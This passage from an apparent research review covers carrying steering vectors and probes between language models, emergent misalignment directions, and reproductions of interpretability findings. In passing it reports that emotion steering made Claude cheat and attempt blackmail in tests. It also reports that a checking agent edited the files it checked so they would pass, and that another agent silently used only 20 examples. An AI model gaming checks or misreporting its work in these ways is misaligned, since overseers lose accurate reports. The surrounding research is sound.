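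Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing every tool on organisms made by several training methods and from more than one base model, with the trait equally strong in each. All their own models have about a billion parameters and harmless quirks, so deception in a large model could be easier or harder to detect. Their advice also applies to research on emergent misalignment. Vetter and colleagues found similar categories of features in four misaligned models, but they had made all four by supervised fine-tuning on narrow sets of harmful advice. Their result is evidence that the finding holds across models trained the same way, but nobody has yet shown that it holds across training methods.

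## Moving vectors and probes from one model to another

Separately trained models, unlike a base model and its chat version, don't share coordinates, so a vector has to be converted with a fitted map before it can be used in the other model. Studies that have tried this mostly agree that there is some transfer, but they agree less on how much, partly because only some of them tested whether a random vector would do as well.

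### Fitting the map

Sadeghi and Becker follow a typical procedure. They ran two models, A and B, on 12,800 unlabelled passages from Wikipedia and kept each model's activation at the last token. Both models read the same passages, so the activations form pairs even when the tokenizers differ. They then looked for the matrix M and offset b that minimise

Σ ‖h_B − M·h_A − b‖² + α‖M‖²

where the sum runs over the passages. The second term keeps the entries of M small, which matters because M has millions of them. Sadeghi and Becker chose α on 3,200 further passages, and fitted a second map, h_A ≈ N·h_B + c, in the opposite direction. N is not the inverse of M, which does not exist when the models have different widths.

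A steering vector v becomes M·v in model B, and a probe w becomes Nᵀw, the transpose of the reverse map applied to w. The steering rule holds because, if A's activation moves from h_A to h_A + v, its translation in B moves by

M·(h_A + v) + b − (M·h_A + b) = M·v

and the offset cancels. The probe rule comes from translating B's activation back into A's coordinates and scoring it there:

w·h_A ≈ w·(N·h_B + c) = (Nᵀw)·h_B + w·c

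The last term adds the same amount to every score, so it cannot change the AUROC.

The two rules can give very different results. Suppose model A represents a concept as the first number minus the second, so that (1, −1) is both the difference in means and a perfect probe. Model B stores the same numbers but multiplies the first by 10.

| Text | Activation in A | Score in A | Activation in B | Score with (0.1, −1) | Score with (10, −1) |
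|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive 1 | (5, 4) | 1 | (50, 4) | 1 | 496 |
| Positive 2 | (2, 1) | 1 | (20, 1) | 1 | 199 |
| Negative 1 | (4, 5) | −1 | (40, 5) | −1 | 395 |
| Negative 2 | (1, 2) | −1 | (10, 2) | −1 | 98 |

The probe rule gives (0.1, −1), which reproduces A's scores. The steering rule gives (10, −1), which equals B's difference in means but ranks one of the four pairs wrongly when used as a probe. The two results come from the same vector but are 79 degrees apart. If the map is a pure rotation, the rules agree, because the transpose of the reverse map equals the forward map.

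### Transfer between sizes of one family

Researchers can fit a map between models without using activations. The unembedding matrix holds one vector per token, and models in a family usually share a tokenizer, so their vectors can be matched by token. In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) paired these vectors for 100,000 tokens, fitted a map by least squares, and applied it to steering vectors from the middle of the network. This can work because a vector added to the residual stream in an early layer partly persists to the last layer.

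Lee and colleagues moved vectors for seven behaviours, including refusal, sycophancy and hallucination, from the 1- and 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 models into the 8-billion-parameter one, and vectors for toxicity between sizes of GPT-2. In most cases the receiving model behaved much as it did with its own vector. They did not compare the moved vectors with random ones, though a random vector would be unlikely to shift most of the seven behaviours in the intended direction.

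They also checked whether the angles between tokens' vectors were similar across models. The angles matched well across most GPT-2 and Llama 3 sizes but poorly across Gemma 2 sizes, where they did not test steering. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* tested steering on Gemma 2 with a map fitted on activations, and its refusal vector transferred. So a mismatch in these angles doesn't rule out transfer, perhaps because a general linear map can stretch the space as well as rotate it.

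That paper's hypothesis is that models trained on the same data with the same tokenizer share one universal set of features, which each model compresses into its own number of dimensions. If so, a linear map plus an offset should convert one model's activations into another's. The researchers fitted such a map on ten million tokens of general text, and mixed in chat logs for the instruction-tuned models.

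Two details of the tests weaken the evidence. The researchers steered Gemma-2-9B with its own vectors and with vectors from Gemma-2-2B, and found that its preferences on multiple-choice questions were highly correlated under the two. But the same model was answering the same questions both times, so the correlation would be exactly 1 with no steering at all. Correlating the *changes* that each vector caused would have been more informative. They also computed the carried vector as M·v + b. The offset b should have cancelled, and keeping it adds the same amount to every carried vector, whatever the concept. The refusal vector evidently still worked, but a short vector might not.

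The paper also describes concurrent work by Oozeer and colleagues, who mostly used a nonlinear map and reported mixed or negative results for this simpler kind.

#### Model stitching

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, trained the forward and reverse maps together, with a penalty when mapping an activation to the other model and back did not return the original. They tested each map by translating one model's activations partway through the network (about three quarters of the way for Gemma) and running the rest of the other model on the result. When Gemma-2-9B continued from Gemma-2-2B's activations, its next-token loss rose from 2.36 to 3.28. In the other direction, the smaller model's loss rose only from 2.52 to 2.73. The small model's activations evidently lack information that the large model uses. Also, a map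 from the small model's 2,304 dimensions into the large model's 3,584 can reach at most 2,304 of them.

Probes transferred well from the smallest Pythia model (70 million parameters) to the next smallest (160 million). Averaged over eight classification datasets, the transferred probes were about as accurate as probes trained on the larger model.

Steering vectors transferred less consistently. Chen and colleagues computed a vector for each of several European languages from 100 pairs of sentences and used it to make Gemma answer in that language, on 163 test prompts that didn't request one. The transferred vectors worked on average, but results varied sharply by language. Some vectors did almost as well as the target model's own vector and others had almost no success, with more frequent languages tending to do better. Vectors for following formatting instructions gave weaker results.

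The transferred SAE features split in a similar way. Features that respond to sentence structure, such as the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently. Features that respond to meaning tended to transfer either well or badly. So if one language vector works in a second model, that is poor evidence that another language vector will.

Even the successful transfers of language vectors used some labelled data from the target model. Chen and colleagues set the steering strength by measuring how strongly text in the desired language activated the transferred direction in that model.

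### Probes and steering vectors between three families

Because Chen and colleagues moved probes in Pythia and steering vectors in Gemma, their results cannot show which of the two transfers better. Sadeghi and Becker moved both between the same instruction-tuned models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. Three models give six ordered pairs, and two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment, make twelve tests. In each one they compared the carried direction with the target's own:

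probe share = (AUROC of carried probe − 0.5) / (AUROC of own probe − 0.5)

steering share = effect of carried vector / effect of own vector

If the target's own probe has an AUROC of 0.97 and the transferred probe has 0.90, the probe share is 0.40/0.47, or 85%. They again compared steering effects at equal side effects, so a vector could not score better just by being longer.

| Source → target | Truthfulness: probe | Truthfulness: steering | Sentiment: probe | Sentiment: steering |
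|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama → Qwen | 81% | 64% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama → Gemma | 89% | 44% | 86% | 72% |
| Qwen → Llama | 83% | 54% | 91% | 65% |
| Qwen → Gemma | 88% | 53% | 91% | 70% |
| Gemma → Llama | 91% | 62% | 91% | 70% |
| Gemma → Qwen | 89% | 69% | 91% | 81% |

Probes moved to another model kept 81% to 91% of their performance above chance, while steering vectors kept a smaller share of their effect in 11 of the 12 tests. But Sadeghi and Becker had decided in advance to count a share of at least 80% as strong and one below 50% as weak. By that rule, only the truthfulness test from Llama to Gemma showed strong sharing for the probe and weak sharing for steering. Two sentiment tests showed strong sharing for both, and the other nine were inconclusive, mostly because the steering share fell between 50% and 80%. Sadeghi and Becker therefore call the result a tendency. The 12 tests are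 also not independent, since each model appears in four of the six pairs.

AUROC also overstates how well probes transfer. Suppose the target model's own probe has an AUROC of 0.97, and a transferred probe keeps only two thirds of that probe's separation between the classes. The transferred probe's AUROC is about 0.90, which is still 84% of the performance above chance. When Sadeghi and Becker compared separations instead, transferred probes kept 65% to 79% and beat steering in nine tests, including all six on truthfulness. The evidence that probes transfer better than steering is therefore stronger for truthfulness than for sentiment.

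Some of the steering loss may come from the maps. They explained 48% to 70% of the variance in the target model's activations on neutral text, but only 13% to 47% on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment.

#### Using the wrong rule

Sadeghi and Becker also moved probes with the steering rule and steering vectors with the probe rule. Probes moved into Gemma with the steering rule kept between −10% and 17% of their performance, compared with 86% to 91% with the probe rule. Steering vectors moved with the probe rule did worse than with the steering rule in all twelve tests. In ten tests, a map restricted to a rotation moved probes about as well as the general map, which supports the idea that models differ mainly in orientation. They did not test the rotation map on steering vectors.

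The sentiment vectors carried into Gemma had about 70% of the effect of Gemma's own vector, even though their cosine similarities with it were −0.17 and −0.02. Gemma's own vector, a difference in means, lies mostly along directions unrelated to sentiment, so a carried vector can point away from it and still shift sentiment in the intended direction. Cosine similarity alone was therefore a poor measure of whether these vectors transferred.

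#### The test with a random vector

The paper tests a random steering vector for only one concept, "unknown", which is drawn from a set of 4,000 factual questions. It measures how often steering towards "unknown" turned a wrong answer into "I don't know", on questions where the model had given varying wrong answers when asked repeatedly. The first three columns below are increases in percentage points. The last column subtracts the random vector's effect from both the carried and the native effect before dividing. This calculation is not in the paper.

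| Source → target | Carried vector | Random vector | Target's own vector | Steering share | Share beyond random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama → Qwen | 12.0 | 9 | 30.1 | 40% | 14% |
| Gemma → Qwen | 23.9 | 9 | 30.1 | 79% | 71% |
| Qwen → Llama | 13.2 | 7 | 44.4 | 30% | 17% |
| Gemma → Llama | 14.4 | 7 | 44.4 | 32% | 20% |
| Llama → Gemma | 10.4 | 1 | 18.3 | 57% | 54% |
| Qwen → Gemma | 7.3 | 1 | 18.3 | 40% | 36% |

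In half of the pairs, less than a quarter of the concept-specific effect carried over, while probes for the same concept kept 89% to 96% of their performance. It's harder to say how much a random vector would affect truthfulness and sentiment. Almost any disturbance can make an uncertain model abstain, but there is no particular reason for a random vector to favour true answers over false ones.

### Misalignment directions in four families

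Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, included random vectors as a standard part of the test and reached a different conclusion. Syed fine-tuned small models from four families (Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-2-2B and Ministral-3-3B) on the insecure code used by Betley and colleagues. Syed then measured code spillover by counting how many answers to 115 prompts contained code or references to it. The count rose from 4 in each original model to 76 in Qwen, 72 in Llama, 50 in Ministral and 43 in Gemma.

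Code spillover is a narrow proxy for emergent misalignment. The fine-tuned Llama put code in 12 of its 15 answers to neutral reasoning questions, which is odd but not malicious.

For each model, Syed computed a direction by subtracting the original model's mean final-layer activation from the fine-tuned model's on the same 115 prompts. Subtracting this direction while the fine-tuned model ran removed code from between 21 and 51 answers, depending on the model. Adding it to the original model had no effect in three model families and a small effect in Qwen, so the direction was better at suppressing the behaviour than at producing it.

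Syed then tried three kinds of control of the same length: a random vector, a vector at right angles to the real one, and a vector from the wrong layer. Syed counted a direction as specific if every control had less than half its effect. Qwen, Llama and Ministral met this standard. Gemma was borderline, because one of four random vectors had too large an effect.

In another control, Syed fine-tuned Qwen on secure code. The resulting direction separated the fine-tuned model from the original no better than chance, with an effect size of exactly zero. Syed takes this as evidence that the insecure-code direction reflects the content of the training data. But an effect of exactly zero is surprising, since fine-tuning on any data would normally shift the activations at least slightly.

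#### Donors and receivers

Syed fitted the maps that carry directions between families on the same 115 prompts later used for testing, instead of on neutral text. Gemma's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so 115 prompts are far too few to determine a map on their own. The table shows how many of the 115 answers lost their code, with each model's own direction on the diagonal.

| Source of direction | Into Qwen | Into Llama | Into Gemma | Into Ministral |
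|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 38 (own) | 46 | 0 | 25 |
| Llama | 0 | 51 (own) | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma | 43 | 23 | 21 (own) | 20 |
| Ministral | 1 | 13 | 0 | 38 (own) |

Syed calls Gemma and Qwen donors and Llama a receiver. Directions from all three other models worked in Llama, but Llama's own direction worked in none of them. Gemma showed the reverse pattern. It was the most consistent donor even though it had the least code spillover after fine-tuning. Syed leaves this as an open question.

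All six successful transfers failed the random-vector control because a random vector of the same length produced at least half the effect each time. The table's results may therefore need less explanation than they seem to, and Gemma's success as a donor is not evidence that its direction captures something general about misalignment.

Syed suggests that the target models are sensitive to disturbance near the misalignment direction. But in the within-model tests, random vectors at the same layers of the same models removed code from at most two answers. The random vectors differed in length between the two sets of tests, because Syed matched them to the model's own direction in the within-model tests and to the carried direction in the transfer tests. The carried directions were therefore probably longer, which would also fit with Gemma's direction working better in Qwen than Qwen's own.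 The paper does not report the lengths, so this is a guess. Sadeghi and Becker avoided the problem by comparing all vectors at the same level of side effects.

Directions moved between models worked better for detecting fine-tuning than for steering. In 11 of the 12 pairs, they separated fine-tuned from original activations with 72% to 93% accuracy. Llama's direction did so in all three other models but steered none of them. Syed concludes that a developer could use a direction from one family to screen models from another. However, the results with Gemma as the target are too unstable to rely on. Qwen's direction was only 23% accurate there, and the confidence intervals for all three source models ran from 20% or lower up to 97%.

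This may be because Syed transferred the directions with the steering rule and then used them as probes. That combination failed on Gemma in Sadeghi and Becker's tests, although they used a different version of Gemma. Anyone who plans to build a screening tool this way should first repeat the experiment with the probe rule.

### Word vectors and a rotation

All the maps so far could stretch and shear the space, apart from the rotation that Sadeghi and Becker tried for probes. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, tested whether a rotation is enough for steering. They used the Jacobian lens, which gives every word t a vector at a chosen layer:

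v_t = Jᵀu_t

Here u_t is the word's unembedding vector, and J is the average effect that a small change at that layer has on the final activations. Adding v_t to the activations raises the score of word t. Many words are single tokens in every model's vocabulary, so researchers can pair the vectors by word, as Lee and colleagues did with unembeddings.

Murphy and Brostow fitted each rotation on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 other words with different stems. They used models from the Pythia, Qwen3, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, and compared the transferred vectors with the target model's own vectors, random directions and a rotation fitted on shuffled words. They report that a rotation recovers 92% of the steering ability of the best unrestricted linear map. This figure compares two maps, so it doesn't measure how close the transferred vectors came to the target model's own.

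The models' geometry is similar, which supports this result. Murphy and Brostow built a table of the similarities between 1,456 words in each model, then compared the tables using a score that is 1 when they are proportional and about 0 when they are unrelated. Between models from different families, the score rose from 0.50 in the first layer to 0.78 in late layers. Unembedding vectors alone gave 0.64, and shuffling the words gave 0.002. Agreement also increased with model size up to about a billion parameters, then levelled off.

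A rotation even worked between text and images. Researchers took the vector for "elephant" minus the vector for "dog" from Llama-3.1-8B, which reads only text, and rotated it into the part of Qwen3-VL-2B that processes images. When they added the rotated vector to the model's representation of a photograph of a dog, the model answered that it saw an elephant. They had fitted the rotation on 1,446 words that included neither animal.

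Murphy and Brostow show that if a model's coordinates are stretched, the Jacobian-lens vectors transform like probes, yet they use these vectors for steering. The rules for transforming probes and steering vectors give the same direction only when the models differ by a rotation, up to overall scale. Murphy and Brostow's success is therefore some evidence that the parts of the models' activations that influence word choice differ mainly by a rotation, which McCann had found only for copies of one architecture. But each of these vectors is defined by its effect on a single word, so a rotation that maps them correctly may still map refusal or truthfulness badly.

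### What a successful transfer shows

Each of these maps comes from data on both models, so a developer cannot use a transfer to predict what is inside a model that nobody has run. A map can also link two directions because they tend to be active in the same texts. Suppose model A's truthfulness direction and model B's formal-style direction are both usually active in encyclopaedic prose. A map fitted on Wikipedia could then send A's truthfulness direction to B's formal-style direction. If the transferred vector made B more truthful, that would show that the two directions are linked across texts, but not that both models use the same mechanism.

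Fitting the map on unlabelled neutral text reduces this risk, because the map isn't directly exposed to the concept. When researchers fit it on the test prompts, as Syed did, the map can learn the behaviour from the target model's own activations. Steering with a random vector of equal length tests whether any vector of that size would have the same effect. Sending the random vector through the map first is a stricter control, since the map may tend to produce directions to which the target is sensitive. The work on refusal in non-transformer models used this stricter control.

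A transfer can fail because the map is poor or because the wrong layers were paired, which may have happened with some of the languages Chen and colleagues studied.

Transferring a single refusal vector is rarely worthwhile, because a few hundred requests are enough to compute one from scratch, and a vector computed on the target model itself usually works better. A map is more useful when a developer has many probes with expensive labels, because one map can transfer all of them, or when the developer has to train SAEs. Chen and colleagues started an SAE for the larger Pythia model from a transferred copy of the smaller model's SAE and, at high levels of accuracy, needed 30% to 50% less computation than training from scratch.

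## Reproductions of individual published results

Researchers who repeat a published paper's experiments on a new model can find the same effect but no support for the paper's explanation of it, as has happened with some refusal directions.

Early work on locating facts in language models showed that an effect can be real while its usual explanation is wrong. Meng and colleagues (2022) introduced causal tracing to find where a model stores a fact. They added noise to the activations for a sentence's subject, such as "the Eiffel Tower", until the model no longer completed the sentence correctly. When they then restored the original activations one at a time, those in the middle layers at the subject's last token brought back the correct answer. Editing the weights of a middle layer also changed the model's answer, which seemed to confirm that the fact was stored there.

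In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase and co-authors tested that inference by editing other layers as well. The tracing results were almost no help in predicting which layer was best to edit. The edits by Meng and colleagues worked, but a successful edit does not show that its location was necessary or better than any other.

### Planning a rhyme

The clearest example of an effect that was reproduced when its explanation was not comes from work on rhyming poetry. Lindsey and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans a rhyme before it writes the line. Given a line about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it, the model ended the next line with "rabbit". The researchers analysed the model with a cross-layer transcoder, which is related to the SAE. Each transcoder feature reads from one layer and writes to that layer and later ones. Features for "rabbit"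 and "habit" were active on the newline token, before the model had written any of the second line.

The researchers then suppressed those features and added one for "green". This changed the last word of the line only when done at the newline, several tokens before the rhyme. In a separate test on 25 poems, adding a feature for a new word made the line end in that word 70% of the time.

Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tried to reproduce this result in four base models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, using public transcoders. The main test used seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme. Each prompt was a four-line poem that stopped just before its last word. Jacopin suppressed features for the natural rhyme, added a feature for a different word, and repeated the intervention at every token in the prompt.

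| Finding in Claude 3.5 Haiku | Result in the small open models |
|---|---|
| Steering works at only one token | Held in all seven combinations |
| That token is the newline before the line | Not found; it was the last token before the rhyme in six combinations and the one before that in the seventh |
| Features for the planned word are active at the newline | Not found; features for rhyming words were about as common there as in the middle of a line |

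The curve has the same shape as the published one, flat except for a single spike, but the spike is at the last token, where it is not evidence of planning. The activation at that token determines the next word directly, so adding a vector that favours "around" there makes "around" more likely whether or not the model has planned anything. Random features also had their largest effects at the last token, though these were far smaller. At the spike, adding the vector raised the probability of the new word to 0.48 in Gemma and 0.85 in Llama, enough to change the text. In the five Qwen combinations, the probability never exceeded 0.01. Jacopin had described a curve of this kind as a replication in an earlier paper.

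#### Letting the model write the whole line

If a prompt ends just before the rhyme, the model has nothing left to plan. Jacopin therefore cut the poems off at the newline before the last line, steered there, and had the models write that line. In Gemma, the word added by steering became the first word in 703 of 720 lines. One of these lines, "Around the beach he soon found out", starts with the added word but keeps the poem's original rhyme.

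Jacopin decided in advance to count a line as redirected if its last word rhymed with the added word. In Gemma, 38 of 720 steered lines met this rule, compared with 21 of 720 unsteered ones. Excluding lines that ended by repeating the added word itself, the counts are 23 and 17, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The other combinations showed no clear increase either. In every case, the test could detect a rate of about 6% or less, far below the 70% reported for Claude.

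Jacopin also counted the lines that had the new rhyme but did not contain the added word. There were 17 without steering and none with it, which Jacopin takes as a sign that steering removes rhymes the model would have produced by itself. That conclusion is unreliable because only 17 of the 720 steered lines lacked the added word, and at the unsteered rate fewer than one of those would be expected to have the new rhyme.

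The last test did not use a transcoder. Jacopin wrote pairs of poems that were identical up to the last word of the third line, which set a different rhyme in each poem. In Gemma, Jacopin replaced the newline's activation at every layer with the one from the other poem. The rhyme switched in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement, a difference that is again within chance. The original final word was still in the prompt, so Gemma may use that word to choose the rhyme when it reaches the end of the next line.

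#### Why the claim about Claude still stands

As Jacopin acknowledges, these results do not refute the claim about Claude. Jacopin estimates that Claude 3.5 Haiku is 100 to 1,000 times larger than the open models, and Hanna and Ameisen (2026) reported that planning grows stronger with size in Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The methods also differed. Jacopin searched for features that promote rhyming words, which favours features that act just before a word appears, whereas Lindsey and colleagues traced backwards from a particular completion. Even Lindsey and colleagues found planned-word features in only about half of their poems.

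A simpler method can also give different results in different model families. Maar and colleagues (2026) steered rhyming in 23 models with difference-in-means vectors. When Jacopin repeated their procedure on Llama 3.2 3B, the share of lines that rhymed fell from 60% to 30%, as Maar and colleagues had reported, though only six lines changed. In Gemma 2 2B, the same kind of vector raised the share by 20 percentage points.

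### Facts against false statements in the prompt

Changing the prompt can undo a result even in the model where researchers first found it. Ortu and colleagues (2024) gave models prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can answer "Apple" from memory or copy "Google" from the prompt. They concluded that attention matters more than the other part of each layer, the multi-layer perceptron, and that a few specialised attention heads determine the answer. When they multiplied by five the attention that two of these heads in GPT-2 small paid to the false answer, the share of true answers rose from 4% to 50%.

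Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms,"* reproduced most of this in the two original models, GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B. When they made the same change to the two heads in GPT-2, the share of true answers rose from 5% to 46%. They then varied the model, the prompt and the subject matter.

In Llama 3.1 8B, they found the same competition between memory and copying, but the attention heads were much less specialised, and only one strongly favoured the false answer. Switching it off, or strengthening the two heads that most favoured the true answer, raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%. They located the heads with the logit lens, which may work poorly in this model, so they could not tell whether the competition involves more heads in Llama or the method missed the important ones.

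The original prompt repeats a sentence almost word for word, which encourages copying. Dotsinski and colleagues replaced the second sentence with a question, such as which company developed the iPhone. In GPT-2, this alone raised the share of true answers from 5% to 50%, about as much as the change to the heads had. When they combined the two changes, they reported 94% true answers, but this excludes about 1,400 prompts on which the model gave neither the true nor the false answer. With those included, the share is 64%.

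The subject matter also changed the results. More than half of the original prompts were about vehicles or computers, and most of those asked who made a product whose name begins with the company's, such as "Honda Aviator", so the prompt already contained the answer. Ortu and colleagues had reported that the model stores the true answer at the subject's position. Dotsinski and colleagues found little sign of this on prompts about art or law, where the subject usually does not contain the answer. After they changed the two heads, true answers outnumbered false ones only in three categories related to technology or vehicles. Adjusting these heads to make GPT-2 more factual would therefore help mostly on questions that already contain the answer.

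### Emotion vectors

The best-known claim about emotions comes from Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions. They computed a difference-in-means vector for each emotion, using all the stories as the baseline, and removed the directions that vary most in emotionally neutral text. As in psychological models of emotion, the vectors' first principal component tracks valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and the second tracks arousal (how excited it is). Steering along the vectors changed Claude's preferences and made it more likely to cheat on tasks and to attempt blackmail in tests.

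Two studies repeated the geometric part in open models. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) used two instruction-tuned models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) used the base version of Gemma 2 27B. The last two rows of the table give the correlation between the component and people's ratings of the same emotions.

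| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Apertus-8B | Gemma-4-E4B | Gemma 2 27B base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories per emotion | 1,200 | 9 | 9 | 1,200 |
| Layer | about two-thirds through | best of 31 | best of 40 | two-thirds through |
| Human ratings | Russell and Mehrabian | NRC lexicon | NRC lexicon | Russell and Mehrabian |
| Valence | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Arousal | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.67 |

The valence results look similar across the four models, but the comparison is uneven because the figures for Apertus and Gemma-4 are the highest across all layers and two sets of stories, one written by each model. In Gemma-4, on the stories that Apertus wrote, the component's correlation with valence peaked early, fell almost to zero by layer 18 of 42, and recovered only to about 0.2 in the last layers. A replication that used the original choice of layer would have shown little sign of valence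 in that component. The overall arrangement of the vectors changed much less between layers, so the information may have moved to another component.

Hollowell's reproduction is closer because it fixed the layer in advance and copied every setting Anthropic had disclosed. The first component accounted for 26.7% of the variance, compared with about 27% in Claude. The human ratings included only 45 emotions, so the 95% interval for the valence correlation is wide (0.54 to 0.85), and it includes Claude's 0.81.

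Arousal was less stable, even though its correlation nearly equalled Claude's. It lined up with the second component only from layer 27 onwards, and only when the analysis included all 171 emotions. On random subsets of 27 emotions, the median correlation fell to 0.43. Hollowell therefore does not count arousal as replicated. Van der Ben and colleagues found that the arousal correlation also depends on which model writes the stories. In both of the models they studied, it rose above 0.4 on stories by Gemma-4 but reached at most 0.21 on stories by Apertus.

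Part of the pattern comes from vocabulary. Hollowell repeated the analysis on the vectors Gemma assigns to individual tokens before its first layer, where no information has passed between words. The valence correlation was already 0.48, and the vectors for "afraid" and "scared" had a cosine similarity of 0.96. Stories about similar emotions use similar words, so any model that had learned what the words mean would show much of the same geometry. The arousal correlation was only 0.18, so later layers must contribute most of it.

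Neither study steered a model, so neither tests the claims about cheating and blackmail. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) describes separate work on Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen3 models in which steering along emotion directions changed the emotional tone of the text. That work used a different method, and a change in tone is a much weaker effect than a change in whether a model cheats when given the chance.

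### Detecting an injected concept

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested whether Claude models can report on their own activations. Lindsey told each model that researchers might inject "thoughts" into it, added a steering vector for a concept, and asked whether it detected a thought and what the thought was about. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. They almost never claimed to detect a thought when none had been injected. Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable.

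The detection result has reappeared in several open models. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports it in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and repeats the core experiments on Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. The researchers added the vector only while the model processed the first turn of the conversation, and they measured the probabilities of its answers rather than sampling text. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) also reports detection without false positives in open models, but did not find the underlying mechanism in base models, which suggests that post-training matters. Similarly, in Lindsey's earlier tests of Claude, versions trained to avoid refusals did better than some of the released ones.

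Researchers disagree about what a correct answer shows. A steering vector might make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) reports that Hahami and colleagues found this explains part of the success on yes-or-no questions, although the effect persisted in harder versions of the test that use ten sentences. Singh and colleagues argue that the models may only be detecting that something is unusual. In their experiments, models that passed the original test could not reliably distinguish a change to their activations from a matching change to the input text.

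Models' ability to name an injected concept has held up less well than their ability to detect one. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) found that open models often detected a change but made up what it was about. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) makes the same claim in its title. It includes a control in which a model reads a transcript and judges whether the model in it had received an injection. If it could tell from the transcript alone, detecting an injection would not require access to internal states.

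*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* objects that detecting an anomaly can count as introspection, as long as the report depends on the internal change and does not directly translate it into words. Lindsey proposed a similar condition but did not demonstrate it directly. The reproductions therefore support the claim that some models can detect an intervention, but leave open whether those models have broader knowledge of their own states.

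### Obstacles to repeating a result

Many reproductions run into problems before they can test any claim about the model. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) used an automated system built on Claude Code to check 30 interpretability projects by rerunning their code. More than 90% had at least one reproducibility failure. However, AI agents produced 20 of the projects and people wrote only ten, so this figure is not a failure rate for published papers. The rule was also strict, because a project failed a check if it failed in any of three runs. The agents that produced projects had already fixed some of the errors later in their own code.

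The repository for one paper on removing concepts from models lacked the code for training its probes and testing its robustness to attacks, although the paper reported results for both. Another repository contained a notebook that would not open. In a third project, an AI agent reported a correlation of 0.66, but rerunning the analysis gave 0.72 because the agent had used only the first 20 examples without saying so.

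Three of the researchers checked the same projects by hand. The system found 67 of the 87 problems they identified, and another 51 they had missed. But it needs supervision, because in early runs it sometimes edited the files it was checking so that they would pass.

Available code may still need repair. Dotsinski and colleagues had to assemble the original experiments from several branches of a repository and fix broken scripts. They also found that the original data did not match its description. Ortu and colleagues said they kept only prompts on which the model gave the true answer when nothing contradicted it, but GPT-2 did so on only 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts.

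Missing settings can hinder a reproduction as much as missing code. Lindsey and colleagues gave no steering strengths for the poetry experiment, so Jacopin tried eight. The best value ranged from 1 to 25 depending on the combination. In one Qwen model, replacing a single added feature raised the probability from 3.5 times the baseline to nearly 34,000 times. It was still below 1%, so the ratio alone could make the result look like a dramatic success.

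Small errors in software can also produce a false finding. Jacopin's earlier code read Gemma's activations from the wrong point in each layer, and rhyme features appeared active at the last token. When the activations were read from the correct point, those features were exactly zero. Changing the software version moved one of the main results from 0.777 to 0.687 with the same model weights.

Results from closed models are the hardest to reproduce because outside researchers cannot run the original experiment. Anthropic did not release the emotion stories, the code or the number of layers in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Hollowell had to regenerate all 205,200 stories and match the layer by relative depth. Any difference in the results could come from the new stories, the model or a detail of the method.

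For poetry, Jacopin proposes looking for the smallest open model in which both the curve and the newline features appear. Researchers could start that search on any open model that rhymes reliably and fits on their hardware, because replacing activations between paired poems doesn't require a transcoder.

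## Methods that carry over and findings that must be redone

Jacopin was able to run Anthropic's poetry experiment on small open models, but most of the original result did not appear there. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish two open questions: whether an interpretability method works on kinds of model other than those it was built for, and whether a conclusion about one model family is true of another.

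So far, methods have carried over better than findings. For example, other researchers have repeated Meng and colleagues' fact-locating work using state-space models instead of transformers. Findings are harder to check because nearly everyone studies transformers, so researchers often can't tell which of their observations are specific to transformers.

For the three commonest tools, the division falls roughly as follows.

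| Tool | What a researcher can reuse | What a new model requires again |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | labelled texts, probe design, training code | weights, alarm threshold |
| Difference in means | contrasting prompts | vector, layer, strength, tests for side effects |
| Sparse autoencoder | training text, code | dictionary, descriptions of its features |

The reusable parts are mostly data and code, while the parts to redo are mostly numbers that refer to one model's coordinates. But a claim about a method can also be a finding. For example, in the model-organism experiments by Szablewski and colleagues, whether a tool detected a hidden trait depended on how the researchers had trained that trait into the model.

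### What a laboratory keeps when the model changes

Google DeepMind and Anthropic both published work in January 2026 on using probes to monitor safety in production. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), from Google DeepMind, earlier research shows that probes can detect high-stakes conversations and deceptive intent, often sooner and with less compute than classifiers that read the text. Probes need less compute because they reuse activations the model has already computed, whereas a text classifier usually requires running a second language model.

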